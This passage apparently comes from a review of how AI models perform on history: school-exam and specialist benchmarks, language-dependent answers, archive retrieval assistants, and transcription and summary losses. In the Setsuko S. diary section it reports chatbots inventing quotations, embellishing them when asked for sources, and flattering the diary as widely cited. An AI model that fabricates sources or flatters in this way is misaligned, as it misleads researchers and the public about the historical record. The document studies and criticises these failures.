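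The databank has its own gaps. Its researchers worked mostly from English-language scholarship, and 22,000 of the data points had not yet had the same expert review as the rest, though the team expected review to change fewer than 5% of them. The models' scores are also from 2024, more than two years ago. Complexity Science Hub, the Viennese institute where several of the researchers worked, said the team planned to test newer models and add more data from the Global South.

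### Near-perfect marks in a school examination

Newer models have done extremely well on the history taught in schools. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the history papers from the Polish school-leaving examination, the *Matura*, for 2023, 2024 and 2025. These papers contain short questions about texts, maps, pictures and tables, followed by an essay. Each model answered every short question three times and wrote on all the essay topics, whereas a human candidate chooses one. The marks followed the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

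About half the material was Polish history and half was world history. Almost every model did worse on the Polish half, but the difference was negligible for the top two and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4, for instance, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The best models have therefore nearly closed this gap for a country with a large published literature and a national syllabus. That is encouraging for similar countries, but Poland is far better documented than most of the societies on which the 2024 models did worst.

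The examination papers and their answers are also online, so some may have been in the training data. Trzoss and colleagues think memorised answers are unlikely to explain everything, because the models still failed some questions repeatedly. One question gave two passages from a chronicle and asked which described the later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong every time. They compared what the passages said without considering the context the author wrote in. Another question asked which of three documents was the oldest. Four models recognised the documents but scored nothing in all three attempts.

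Trzoss and colleagues call the first kind of mistake source decontextualisation, which means reasoning from what a source says without considering who wrote it and when. A model might lose only a point or two for this on an exam, but the mistake could do more damage with a colonial archive, because the model might take an official's description of a village as fact without asking what the official could have seen.

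The models showed a different weakness in the essays, where some topics gave a thesis that they should have rejected or accepted only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey did most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for such theses in 66.7% of the relevant runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model, did so in only 11.1%. For three of the four companies in the test, the newer model wrongly agreed more often than the older one, though Grok improved.

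The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so each model probably wrote only about nine of these essays, and the ranking of the models could easily change with more. The marking is more worrying, because essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the right one. A near-perfect mark is therefore almost no evidence that the model reached a sound historical judgement.

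### Questions that specialists would ask

Models look much weaker when historians set questions from their own research. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, introduced ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the imperial examination that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 marking criteria, an average of 27 for each question. The score is the points a model earns, minus penalties for faults such as invented facts, divided by the points available:

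max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

On questions testing terms, facts and historical reasoning about China's imperial examination system, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7 and GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned on, scored 14.1. Models did much better at writing an examination essay as a Qing dynasty candidate would have, following the period's rules of form and avoiding its forbidden characters. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on that task.

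The models did worst on criteria that required bringing together conflicting records or scholarly views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of these criteria, and none met more than about 23%. There were only 97 such criteria, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the result fits models' tendency to recall one account of a disputed fact and drop the other.

The criteria are demanding, and a short, correct answer could miss many of them, so a score of 28 doesn't mean that a model knows 28% of what a historian knows. The prompt also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26.0 when asked for professional work and 20.1 when asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gao and colleagues also gave questions to about twenty history professors and doctoral students. Historians who could consult references did far better than the models on terms and facts, but the best models were competitive on historical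 reasoning and the imitation essays.

Another complication is that DeepSeek-R1, one of the 18 models tested, also marked the answers. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with those of human historians, the highest of six candidate judges. It finished second in the test, with a score of 26.9. Models trained on a lot of Chinese text generally did well, as one would expect if exposure improves recall, but a Chinese judge might also have favoured answers that resembled its own.

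Officials, candidates and scholars left extensive writings about the examination, so gaps in the archives alone can't explain the low scores. The scores suggest that even where the record is rich, a model may know little beyond a general account.

### A different past in each language

The language of a question can also affect which account a model gives. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 disputed statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay.

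In every language, the models largely agreed that the Antonescu regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. Their answers differed more on national questions. One statement held that Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War, had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. The Hungarian answers' agreement with the overall consensus was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a statement praising the early rule of the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Russian answers scored 0.15. Cocu and colleagues attribute such differences to the national narratives in each language's training data. That is plausible, but they could not inspect the data. Translation may also matter, since a word such as "irrefutable", which the Ceaușescu statement used, may be stronger in one language than in another.

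The answers also changed when nothing else did. Cocu and colleagues put each question to each model four times. All four yes-or-no answers matched in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. This sounds worse than it is. If a model gives its usual answer with probability q, the chance that four answers match is:

q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴

A model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time would give that answer in all four runs about 75% of the time. The instructions also prohibited answers such as "it depends", which would often have been the most accurate reply to a disputed statement. More troubling, models sometimes said yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating. A reader in Budapest and a reader in Bucharest could also each get a consistent answer and never learn that the other had received a different one.

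### Why the tests seem to disagree

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five tests of historical skill. The best models did far better than school-leavers on one test but fell well short of specialists on the others. Hutchinson found that performance collapsed when the questions were unlikely to have been in the training data, when they moved from Western to global history, or when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

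The three patterns explain part of the disagreement. The Polish papers were online before the test, and the stronger models of 2024 were weakest on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The form of the answer explains less than one might expect, since the best models scored about 96% on the Polish papers, where candidates write their own answers, and the best model scored 46% on the multiple-choice questions about 600 societies.

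The topics of the questions may matter more. A school syllabus consists of facts that textbooks, encyclopedias and revision websites repeat, so a model has learned from many copies of them. Evidence about whether a particular kingdom had professional judges in the ninth century may appear in one monograph and a few articles. The tests also used different generations of models and were marked differently. An essay that argued the wrong case could get nearly full marks in Poland, while an answer about the Chinese examination lost points for every detail it left out. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same models on all the tests and mark the answers by the same standard.

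Hutchinson's conclusion about reasoning also seems too broad, since in the comparison with historians the best models were competitive on reasoning but lagged on facts. The Polish results partly support the conclusion, because the models had trouble dating sources and arguing against a thesis, but several models answered even those questions correctly.

All these tests share a survivorship bias. Someone has to write an answer key, so the questions can cover only what scholars already know. A test can measure whether a model recalls a poorly known society as well as specialists do, but it can't include people about whom specialists have found nothing. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still have no information about those people.

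### What fills the gap

When a model can't recall something, its answer may state this or may merely sound right. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Jordan Sand (2026), a historian of Japan, describes seeing both with a diary that few people have read. The diarist, whom Sand calls Setsuko S., was 16 when American forces took the Pacific island of Saipan in 1944. She had been evacuated to the Japanese countryside, was going to school and working in an aircraft factory, and had never been on Saipan.

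On 20 August, more than a month after the battle, she wrote about a newspaper story, based on American reports, of civilians who had killed themselves on the island. She hoped to become "no weaker" than the women who had died. Two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in occupied Tokyo. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it isn't online. Sand translated a paragraph of it for students.

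A strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether chatbots had acquired the translation. Sand asked three of them what Setsuko S. had said about Saipan in her diary. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no widely known or verifiable record of such a diary. Gemini Pro described her as a typist who worked for a company on Saipan, and ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. When Sand asked for sources, Gemini and ChatGPT elaborated on what they had made up.

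The chatbots' inventions followed the best-known accounts. Both put the diarist in the middle of the battle of Saipan, although Sand's question didn't mention the battle or place her on the island. Most of what has been written in English about Japan and Saipan concerns the battle. According to Gemini, her diary opened with "Now begins our cave life", a line that popular accounts quote from an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary. Gemini also described her passage from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". But the real entry is valuable to a historian because it records how a patriotic girl far from the fighting absorbed a propaganda story.

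ChatGPT also called the diary "one of the most frequently cited", and Gemini called it one of the most powerful civilian testimonies. Sand considers this praise sycophantic. It also misleads readers about the diary's provenance, because other historians have presumably checked a frequently cited source. An honest "no record found" would have left the diary as obscure as it was, but the two fabricated diaries obscured it further by putting a more familiar story under her name.

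Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work, but is reluctant to generalise from one quick test. DeepSeek's answer shows that a model can decline to invent, at least in this case. One question isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek is generally more honest or was just lucky.

A model may also give the right answer one day and contradict it the next. Lorna Waddington wanted to know exactly when in 1938 *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book, came out. The date matters because Germany annexed Austria in March of that year and organised a pogrom in November. ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, the prominent Nazi Julius Streicher, as its author. The author was the much less famous Ernst Hiemer. After she corrected this, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary. She checked the diary and found the entry.

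In a later session, ChatGPT told Waddington that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random from the probable options, and a correction in one conversation doesn't change what the model learned in training. So if a model has learned a fact only weakly, it may recall it in one session and miss it in the next. Asking again can show that the answer varies, but Waddington still needed the diary to find out which answer was true.

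Rarity doesn't explain every such failure. She asked Gemini to analyse a passage from *Mein Kampf*, one of the most widely discussed books of the twentieth century. It attributed the passage to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a plausible historical context for the misidentified source.

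## What happens when a chatbot answers from a real archive?

ChatGPT and Gemini invented a diary for Setsuko S. partly because they had no copy of the real one. An archive assistant gives the model real records, which should make it invent less. But the model can use only the few passages that the search selects.

### From a question to an answer

Delépine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, describes how a chatbot answers from the European Parliament's archives. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, even if the passages share no words. The system stores each vector with its passage and with catalogue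 details such as the title and year.

When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system compares the question's vector, q, with a passage's vector, d, by calculating their cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√(Σ qᵢ²) × √(Σ dᵢ²))

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system takes the 20 best matches, and a keyword search for names in the question adds its own ten best. Another program then rescores these 30 for relevance. The system keeps at most eight documents that score more than 40% of the highest score. The language model receives them with the question and writes an answer with references. If each document supplies one passage, the model works from fewer than 2,000 words.

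Because the 40% rule is relative, the best match always passes, however poor it is. If the archive has nothing on a subject, the model may still receive a passage about something else, unless another check blocks it. The model then has to detect that the passage doesn't answer the question.

The archive also sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The model then picks the most probable word at each step, which makes its answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Two people who word the same question differently may still get different documents and answers. Finn and Khosrowi note that nobody has yet studied how much this matters for archive assistants.

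### When officials used different words

Suppose an archive holds Dutch military records from Indonesia, and a user asks whether Dutch troops killed villagers in the war there. The Dutch government called its offensives of 1947 and 1948 "police actions". In one record, invented for this example, an officer reports in Dutch that a police action has restored order in a village. The archive also holds a letter protesting killings in another village, and a press cutting about a massacre in Greece.

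To keep the arithmetic short, the vectors below have only three numbers, which stand roughly for killing, administration and Indonesia. The numbers in a real vector don't have such simple meanings.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | (3, 0, 1) | |
| Protest letter | (3, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
| Cutting about Greece | (3, 1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Officer's report | (1, 3, 1) | 0.38 |

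If the system passes on the two best matches, the model gets the letter and the Greek cutting. It could summarise both accurately and still leave out the village in the officer's report, because it never received the report.

Translation wouldn't solve this, because although a multilingual embedding model can match an English question to a Dutch report, the Dutch phrase *politionele actie* itself means "police action", so the euphemism remains. A user who knew the village's name might find the report through the keyword search, as might a historian who had followed Stoler's advice and learned the officials' own categories first.

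A real embedding model would probably do better than this with "police actions", because many modern books explain that the phrase referred to a war. It would be much less likely to do better with a euphemism that only one district office used. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) expects searching by meaning to find records "hidden by inconsistent terminology". That is reasonable, since a keyword search for "killed" would miss the officer's report entirely. But searching by meaning is likely to work better for euphemisms that historians have already explained than for those they haven't yet noticed.

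### What the archives have built

The European Parliament's assistant, called Ask the EP Archives or Archibot, opened to the public in 2024. According to Euronews (2024), the archives had previously been available only in French. *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, a promotional page by Anthropic, which makes the underlying model, says the tool made 2.1 million documents available and cut search and analysis time by 80%, but doesn't explain how the time saving was measured.

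The chatbot seems to have searched only 75,000 of 1.5 million files, or 5%. Finn and Khosrowi cite a 2024 report that these files had been quality-checked and that each answer drew on at most 10 documents. If each file counts as one document, an answer could use about 0.013% of the searchable files.

A share as small as 0.013% isn't always a problem. One document can be enough to establish who chaired a committee, and historians also cite a tiny fraction of what an archive holds. But ten documents are too few to show how often something happened or how opinion changed over decades. If 200 documents discuss a subject, ten are only 5% of the evidence.

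The 5% is a stricter limit, because a file outside it can't appear in any answer. If the searchable files were a random sample and n files mentioned an event, the chance that at least one of them was searchable would be:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If the index held a random 5% of the files, an event recorded in 60 files would have a 95% chance of appearing in it, and an event recorded in a single file would have a 5% chance. Archivists don't check files at random, so the real chances will differ, but a small index still tends to lose the events with the fewest records. If the assistant finds nothing on a subject, that is weak evidence that the archive has nothing.

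The figures have probably changed since the launch. Delépine gives the limit as eight documents. The searchable collection may have grown too, because the European Parliament's *2024 Jahresbericht*, the German edition of the archives' annual report, says staff checked more than 102,000 records that year. The total also depends on what one counts. The report gives over five million records for the whole archive, and 75,000 would be 1.5% of those.

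The same report contains a good argument for such a tool. The full archive is open only on site in Luxembourg. In 2024 the archivists received 227 requests for records and four study visits, while the public dashboard that includes the chatbot had 14,996 sessions. Not all of those sessions involved the chatbot, but few of those users would have travelled to Luxembourg instead.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is much more critical. Its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) uses documents it obtained from the Parliament, including a test of thirty questions in French. In one answer, the model named "Robert Schuman 7" as a first president, which ICCL thinks may come from the address of a Brussels café. But ICCL says in one sentence that the question was about the European Commission and in the next that it was about the Parliament. Schuman never led the Commission, but he became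 president of the Parliament's forerunner in 1958, and the 7 could be a stray reference number.

ICCL's stronger objection is that the European Parliament expected researchers, archivists and historians to use the tool but opened it to everyone. In August 2026 the Parliament's archive website still offered it as a way to "chat directly with the Archive's documents".

The National Library of Luxembourg released its chatbot a year before the Parliament did. Its *Eluxemburgensia.lu now has a new chatbot* (2023) describes the chatbot as a free experimental tool. According to the help page on eluxemburgensia.lu, the chatbot searches eight million newspaper articles and passes a fixed number of them to ChatGPT. It looks for articles in German and French, whatever language the user writes in.

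In its press material, the National Library of Luxembourg says the chatbot can't list every opening date of the Schueberfouer, an annual funfair, unless a single article gives them all. Anyone who needs every mention of a person or place should use the keyword search.

C2DH (2024), a history centre at the University of Luxembourg, reported that historians who tried the chatbot at a workshop found it good at specific, structured questions about people and events. User ratings are less informative. In slides from the chatbot's first weeks, Maurer (2023), the library's head of IT, reported that 96% of answers had no rating, 2% were rated good and 2% were rated bad. The library has since redesigned the newspaper portal, according to the *BnL Activity Report* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of Europe's national libraries.

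The American project has moved more slowly than its managers planned. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported in 2024 that a public chatbot called Archie AI would launch that December, and that some staff were worried about using AI in archives at all. In NARA's list of AI projects, updated in February 2026, "ArchiAI" is still a pilot search engine for the online catalogue, and a chat interface to the documents is planned but has no date.

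### Finding documents and interpreting them

Finn and Khosrowi argue that archive assistants blur the difference between finding documents and interpreting them. The instructions on the European Parliament's page referred first to typing a search, then to entering a question. One suggested question was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", which calls for an explanation rather than a file. The website also included the claim that the archives "now speak directly to citizens". In training material for the American pilot, the chatbot called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some archivists.

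A historian explaining the treaty would choose sources for reasons that other people could examine, ask who wrote each document and why, and compare their reading with other historians' work. An assistant goes straight from a handful of matching documents to finished prose. Finn and Khosrowi worry that users will mistake the digitised part of an archive for the whole, or forget how many people selected and shaped the documents, as did the commenter who welcomed Archibot as unfiltered history. But they credit the assistants with making clear that an answer relies only on the matching documents, and with sometimes pointing out possible bias in them.

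Finn and Khosrowi also consider the objection that none of this is new. People believed bad histories and took documents at face value long before chatbots, and most of the public never had a precise idea of what an archive was. They reply that the old misunderstanding was fairly safe, because readers who had no idea how much work went into a history book still benefited from the work the historian had done. Readers who use an assistant may be relying on a system that is harder to question and more likely to make mistakes.

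The point about missing work is persuasive, but the point about mistakes needs more evidence because Finn and Khosrowi did not compare the assistants' error rates with those of archivists or historians. Their evidence about users comes mainly from LinkedIn comments, online discussions and press coverage. Comparing the assistants with an expert also sets a high standard, since many users would otherwise have asked a general chatbot that had no documents, or given up.

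Finn and Khosrowi's recommendations would be useful even if the assistants made few mistakes. They say archives should tell users whether a tool is for finding records or interpreting them, and keep the two apart if it does both. They also want archives to state at the start how many documents an answer can draw on and what the collection contains. They would call the result a "document synthesis" instead of an answer and avoid slogans such as "Ask the Archives". They also want warnings about less familiar problems, including wrong references, modern assumptions and safety filters that block some sources.

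They question whether a chatbot is the right format, since its answers can seem complete in a way that a plain list of sources doesn't. Researchers should also be able to download their conversations and document how they used the tool, as a project on the Portuguese Atlantic empire already allows.

General warnings may not achieve much because, as Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge, a user who doesn't know a subject can't tell which statement is wrong. Numbers are more useful because, if the page shows that an answer comes from eight documents out of 75,000 files, the user can see that a subject missing from the answer may still be covered in the archive. The label can't stop the chatbot from repeating the archive's silences, but it makes them easier to notice.

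### What retrieval repairs

The biggest advantage of retrieval over recall is that a fact needs to appear in only one digitised document that the search can find, instead of in hundreds of training documents. A reader can also open the cited document. If an archive scanned Setsuko S.'s diary, an assistant could quote what she wrote about Saipan.

Gonzalez Garcia and Weilbach (2023), in *If the Sources Could Talk*, measured how much retrieval helped four models answer history questions. They wrote 40 questions answerable from a collection of 86 books, mostly about migration, Ireland, Cuba and slavery. Each model answered first without the books, then with four retrieved passages, then with eight. With eight passages, every model scored between 2.5 and 10 percentage points higher than it had without the books, and the average rose from about 71% to 77.5%. Without the books, models tended to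 fail on specific questions, such as the population of Ireland in 1841.

The passages didn't always help. Falcon, the weakest model, answered six of the ten factual questions correctly without passages but only two with eight, perhaps because a small model is easily distracted by irrelevant text. ChatGPT scored 92.5% without passages, higher than any of the four models with them. So a good model answering from memory can beat a weaker model that is given passages, at least on subjects with a large published literature. These were 2023 models, and each question is worth 2.5 points, so the exact differences matter little.

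Delépine goes further and writes that retrieval avoids hallucination, meaning fabrication. A small Polish experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put five questions from a school history textbook to four set-ups: ordinary ChatGPT; ChatGPT told to reason like an analytical researcher; NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieved passages from the textbook; and an agent that worked from the same book but could plan its own searches.

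NotebookLM sounded the most like a textbook, with rich context and long sentences. But it wrote that Stalin began moving away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, in 1792 instead of 1927. The rest of the account made sense, moving from the old policy to central planning and its consequences. Werner calls this a "hinge-fact failure", in which one wrong fact sits at a turning point of an otherwise coherent story. Google doesn't disclose how NotebookLM retrieves text, so the mistake could have come from a badly converted page or from the model's own writing.

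Nearly any reader would notice that Stalin was not alive in 1792. If the answer had said 1925, most pupils would have accepted it, and the link to a respectable textbook would have made them less likely to check.

Of the other set-ups, the agent kept closest to what the school tasks required, though its answers were formulaic. Ordinary ChatGPT was usually accurate but gave the most obvious facts and interpretations. The researcher persona was best at analysing arguments, separating claims about values from claims about evidence, even though it had no book to consult. Access to a source did not make the tone more neutral. On Brexit, NotebookLM used the language of rebuilding a "national soul", while the agent explained which side would appeal to people with which priorities.

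The experiment had only five questions and one striking error, so it can't establish which set-up is most accurate, and Werner doesn't use it to rank them. But it shows that a system can have the right book and still get a central date wrong.

A newer design may help find records that a single search misses. In September 2026 the Swedish National Archives began testing a connection that lets ChatGPT, Claude and Vibe search its collections directly. The searchable material includes millions of transcribed handwritten documents and the finding aids for 80,000 archives, according to Riksarkivet's *Test our new AI integration*. Finding aids describe what is in a collection, so an assistant may be able to direct a researcher to a box that nobody has scanned.

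An assistant with this kind of access can also search more than once. In the Indonesian example, it might find the phrase "police action" in one document and then search for it, which would bring up the officer's report. It is still unclear whether the assistants do this reliably. Riksarkivet is surveying researchers about the connection until the end of the year and warns them that the assistants can misunderstand or misquote what they find.

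## What is lost when a model transcribes or summarises sources?

Even when a search finds the right record, a model can lose part of it while transcribing or summarising it. A loss in transcription does more lasting damage because anything missing from the transcription will also be missing from every search and summary that relies on it. Most search tools work on text, so handwritten pages have to be transcribed before they can be searched.

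### The line that recorded a death

Jesús Sanjurjo, a historian of slavery in the Spanish Atlantic, has spent a year reading the registers of colonial Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The twelve volumes run to tens of thousands of pages and list thousands of prisoners by name, age, legal condition and alleged offence, along with who arrested them and what became of them. Many of the people Sanjurjo studies are known mainly from state records like these. One is Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower who was sentenced in 1836 to 200 lashes and ten years in Melilla, a Spanish enclave in North Africa.

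The project's four researchers, one in Havana and three in Glasgow, could hardly have transcribed so much by hand. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, reports that the model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. When it fails, it usually leaves something out rather than making something up. It may miss a marginal note, a second offence, or the brief line recording a prisoner's death.

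Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because researchers usually check a transcription by looking up each of its statements on the original page. This exposes an invented offence, but gives them no reason to look for a death that the transcription never mentions. To find it, they would have to start from the page or compare two independent readings of it, as the Havana team does. Sanjurjo gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the model drops a line.

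The usual measure of accuracy, the character error rate, gives such omissions little weight:

(wrong characters + missing characters + added characters) / characters on the page

On a page of 2,000 characters, leaving out the word *falleció* ("died") adds 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, the same as eight one-letter spelling mistakes. A transcription that is 99.6% accurate could therefore omit the fact that a prisoner died.

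Omissions also make a historian's counts too low, because no opposite errors offset them. If 100 of 1,000 prisoners died in custody and the model misses a fifth of the death notes without inventing any, the death rate appears to be 8% instead of 10%. If the model had invented as many deaths as it missed, some individual records would be wrong, but the total would be right.

Large historical databases run a similar risk. The team behind the Seshat databank, which supplied the questions about 600 societies, has used models to gather data on assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and other crises in 571 polities, from the 31st century BCE to the present. Collecting such data by hand takes years, according to Zsambok (2026) in *Persuasively Wrong*. Collaborators at the University of Hong Kong had hired more than 100 research assistants for one archaeological database, but the Seshat team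 could not afford to do the same. According to Reddish (2026) in *The Feverish Library*, the team hoped to pinpoint periods of crisis systematically and drew on what the models had learned in training.

People then had to check the models' output, as Holder (2026) describes in *Unravelling Hallucinations*. Checkers can look up the name and date of an invented uprising, but they have neither when a model omits a real one, and the kingdom looks peaceful. The revolts that models miss are probably those with the fewest records.

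### Spelling from the wrong century

A transcription can also change the evidence while keeping every word. Peter the Great simplified the Russian alphabet between 1708 and 1710, and the Bolsheviks simplified it again in 1918, abolishing four letters and the silent "hard sign" at the end of many words. Later editors reprinted Pushkin and Tolstoy in the new spelling, so a model trained on Russian text has learned mostly from modernised versions.

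In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko (2025) had eleven models transcribe 1,030 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. Nobody had put transcriptions of these pages online, so the models could not have memorised them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% of characters wrong, while three existing text-recognition programs got between 22% and 46% wrong on a sample of the pages. This is a large improvement for a library that cannot pay for specialists.

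Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on letters particular to the period was 9.83%, almost three times its overall rate. The models did worst on ї, a letter that printers gradually replaced with і over the eighteenth century. They preserved between 2.1% and 30.3% of its instances, depending on the model. They replaced most of the others with і, making the same change as the printers, but too early. A historian who dated a book from these transcriptions by how often ї appears could place it decades too late.

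Some models also made the text look too old by inserting letters that Peter's reform had removed before any of these books existed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, and Claude 3.7 never did. When Levchenko described the period to the models in Russian, they kept significantly more of the genuine old letters. They also inserted 45% fewer false medieval letters, but these were so rare that the drop could have been chance.

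Levchenko concludes that models treat old Russian as a single period, and that they cannot learn to do better unless their training text includes dates. The first conclusion fits the errors well, but the second goes beyond the evidence, because Levchenko couldn't inspect the training data and one of the models inserted no medieval letters. A small program that Levchenko trained on 575 corrected pages had an error rate of only 1.83%. The study also covers a single typeface, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

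Modernising a source's spelling can remove evidence, though it makes the text easier to search and human editors have done it for a century. After 1918, Russian émigrés kept the old letters in protest against the new regime, and the novelist Ivan Bunin swore never to accept the Bolshevik spelling. If a model modernised an émigré newspaper without recording the change, the articles would read the same, but readers would lose a sign of the editors' politics.

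### A mother's finger

Summaries are meant to leave things out, so they lose far more than transcriptions do. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. ChatGPT left out an episode described by Luisa D., who was seven when it happened. Her mother tried to save a dying child by cutting a finger and giving the child the blood, which provided only "the faintest trace of moisture".

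*Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, the publisher's announcement of Burzlaff's article, quotes his view that this omission alone shows why human historians remain indispensable. A summary could accurately say that the mother struggled to keep her child alive and still leave out what she was driven to do.

The test can't show how often models make such omissions, or whether people make fewer. Burzlaff used one chatbot and a few testimonies, and had no human summaries of the same recordings to compare with ChatGPT's. A 300-word summary of a 15,000-word testimony must leave out most of the detail, whoever writes it. A historian with the same word limit might also have left out the mother's finger, and ChatGPT might have included it if asked again.

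To find a systematic pattern, researchers would need several models and several historians to summarise many testimonies at the same length. Before seeing any summary, another group would list the details in each testimony and sort them into types, such as dates and places, or intimate acts and feelings. Suppose the models kept 30% of the dates and places but only 5% of the intimate details, while the historians kept 20% and 15%. The gap would be 25 percentage points for the models and only 5 for the historians. Length could not explain this difference, because all the summaries were equally long.

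Burzlaff also argues that if AI falters with Holocaust testimony, it will distort subtler histories too, but this doesn't follow, because a chatbot that handles a survivor's grief badly may still summarise a dispute over harbour fees well. His observation that chatbots "excel at coherence but falter at contradiction" seems more likely to apply to other kinds of history. Witnesses hesitate, correct themselves and contradict what they said an hour earlier. A summary that leaves this out removes evidence about how they remember.

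### From some to all

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries of scientific articles, written by ten models, for conclusions broader than those in the original. They also compared model summaries with human ones. A summary might turn a finding about some patients into one about patients in general, change the past tense to the present, or turn a result into a recommendation. In a summary of a historical source, the first kind of change would turn "14 of the 60 households refused to pay the tax" into "villagers refused to pay the tax".

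Models' summaries of medical articles had 4.85 times the odds of containing such a broad conclusion as experts' summaries of the same articles. For example, if 25% of the experts' summaries had one, 62% of the models' would. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so people can shorten a text without broadening it this much.

ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised more when it was asked to be accurate. When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, it produced 45 more broad conclusions than the abstracts contained. When asked to avoid inaccuracies, the excess rose to 60. Peters and Chin-Yee got better results by setting the temperature to zero.

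The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts on this measure, although the comparison with human experts included only GPT models and DeepSeek. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The measure would also need adjusting for history, because many historians use the present tense for past events. But dropping "14 of the 60" from a summary would matter as much in a village history as in a clinical trial, since the other 46 households may have paid willingly.

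### Ten petitions out of two hundred

A summary of many documents has to divide its space among people who disagree. Suppose that an archive holds 200 petitions about a plan to enclose a village common, and that 190 support the plan and 10 oppose it. In a ten-sentence summary that represents everyone in proportion, the opponents get:

10 × 10/200 = 0.5 sentences

If the opponents' proportional share of a summary is half a sentence, a writer can fit "although ten petitioners objected" but not their reasons. If the ten gave five different reasons, each would get a tenth of a sentence. Leaving the opponents out keeps the summary close to the correct proportions, while giving them a full sentence doubles their share.

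Which choice is better depends on what the historian wants to know. Half a sentence on the ten opposing petitions is fair if the question is what most petitioners wanted. If the question is who would lose their grazing, those ten may matter more than the other 190. There may also be only ten because it was dangerous to oppose the landowner, or because most opponents couldn't write. In that case a proportional summary underrepresents the opposition just as the archive does, and a summary that drops the ten leaves it out entirely. The dissent could also be lost before the model starts to write. If an archive assistant picked eight of the 200 petitions at random, there would be a 66% chance that none of them opposed the plan.

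*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models and found that their summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans wrote their opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions. Another program, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

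Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size was not the cause.

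The gaps are small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). People who thought they were in a minority were often unsure of their opinions, and vague opinions are harder to represent. But the result appeared under two quite different definitions of a minority, which overlapped by less than 10%.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) offers a likely reason. Many summarising systems treat frequency as a sign of importance, so they include what most documents repeat. This is often sensible, since a summary of 200 petitions should mention what 190 of them ask for, but it works badly when a historian needs the one petition that differs.

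### The speakers in the middle

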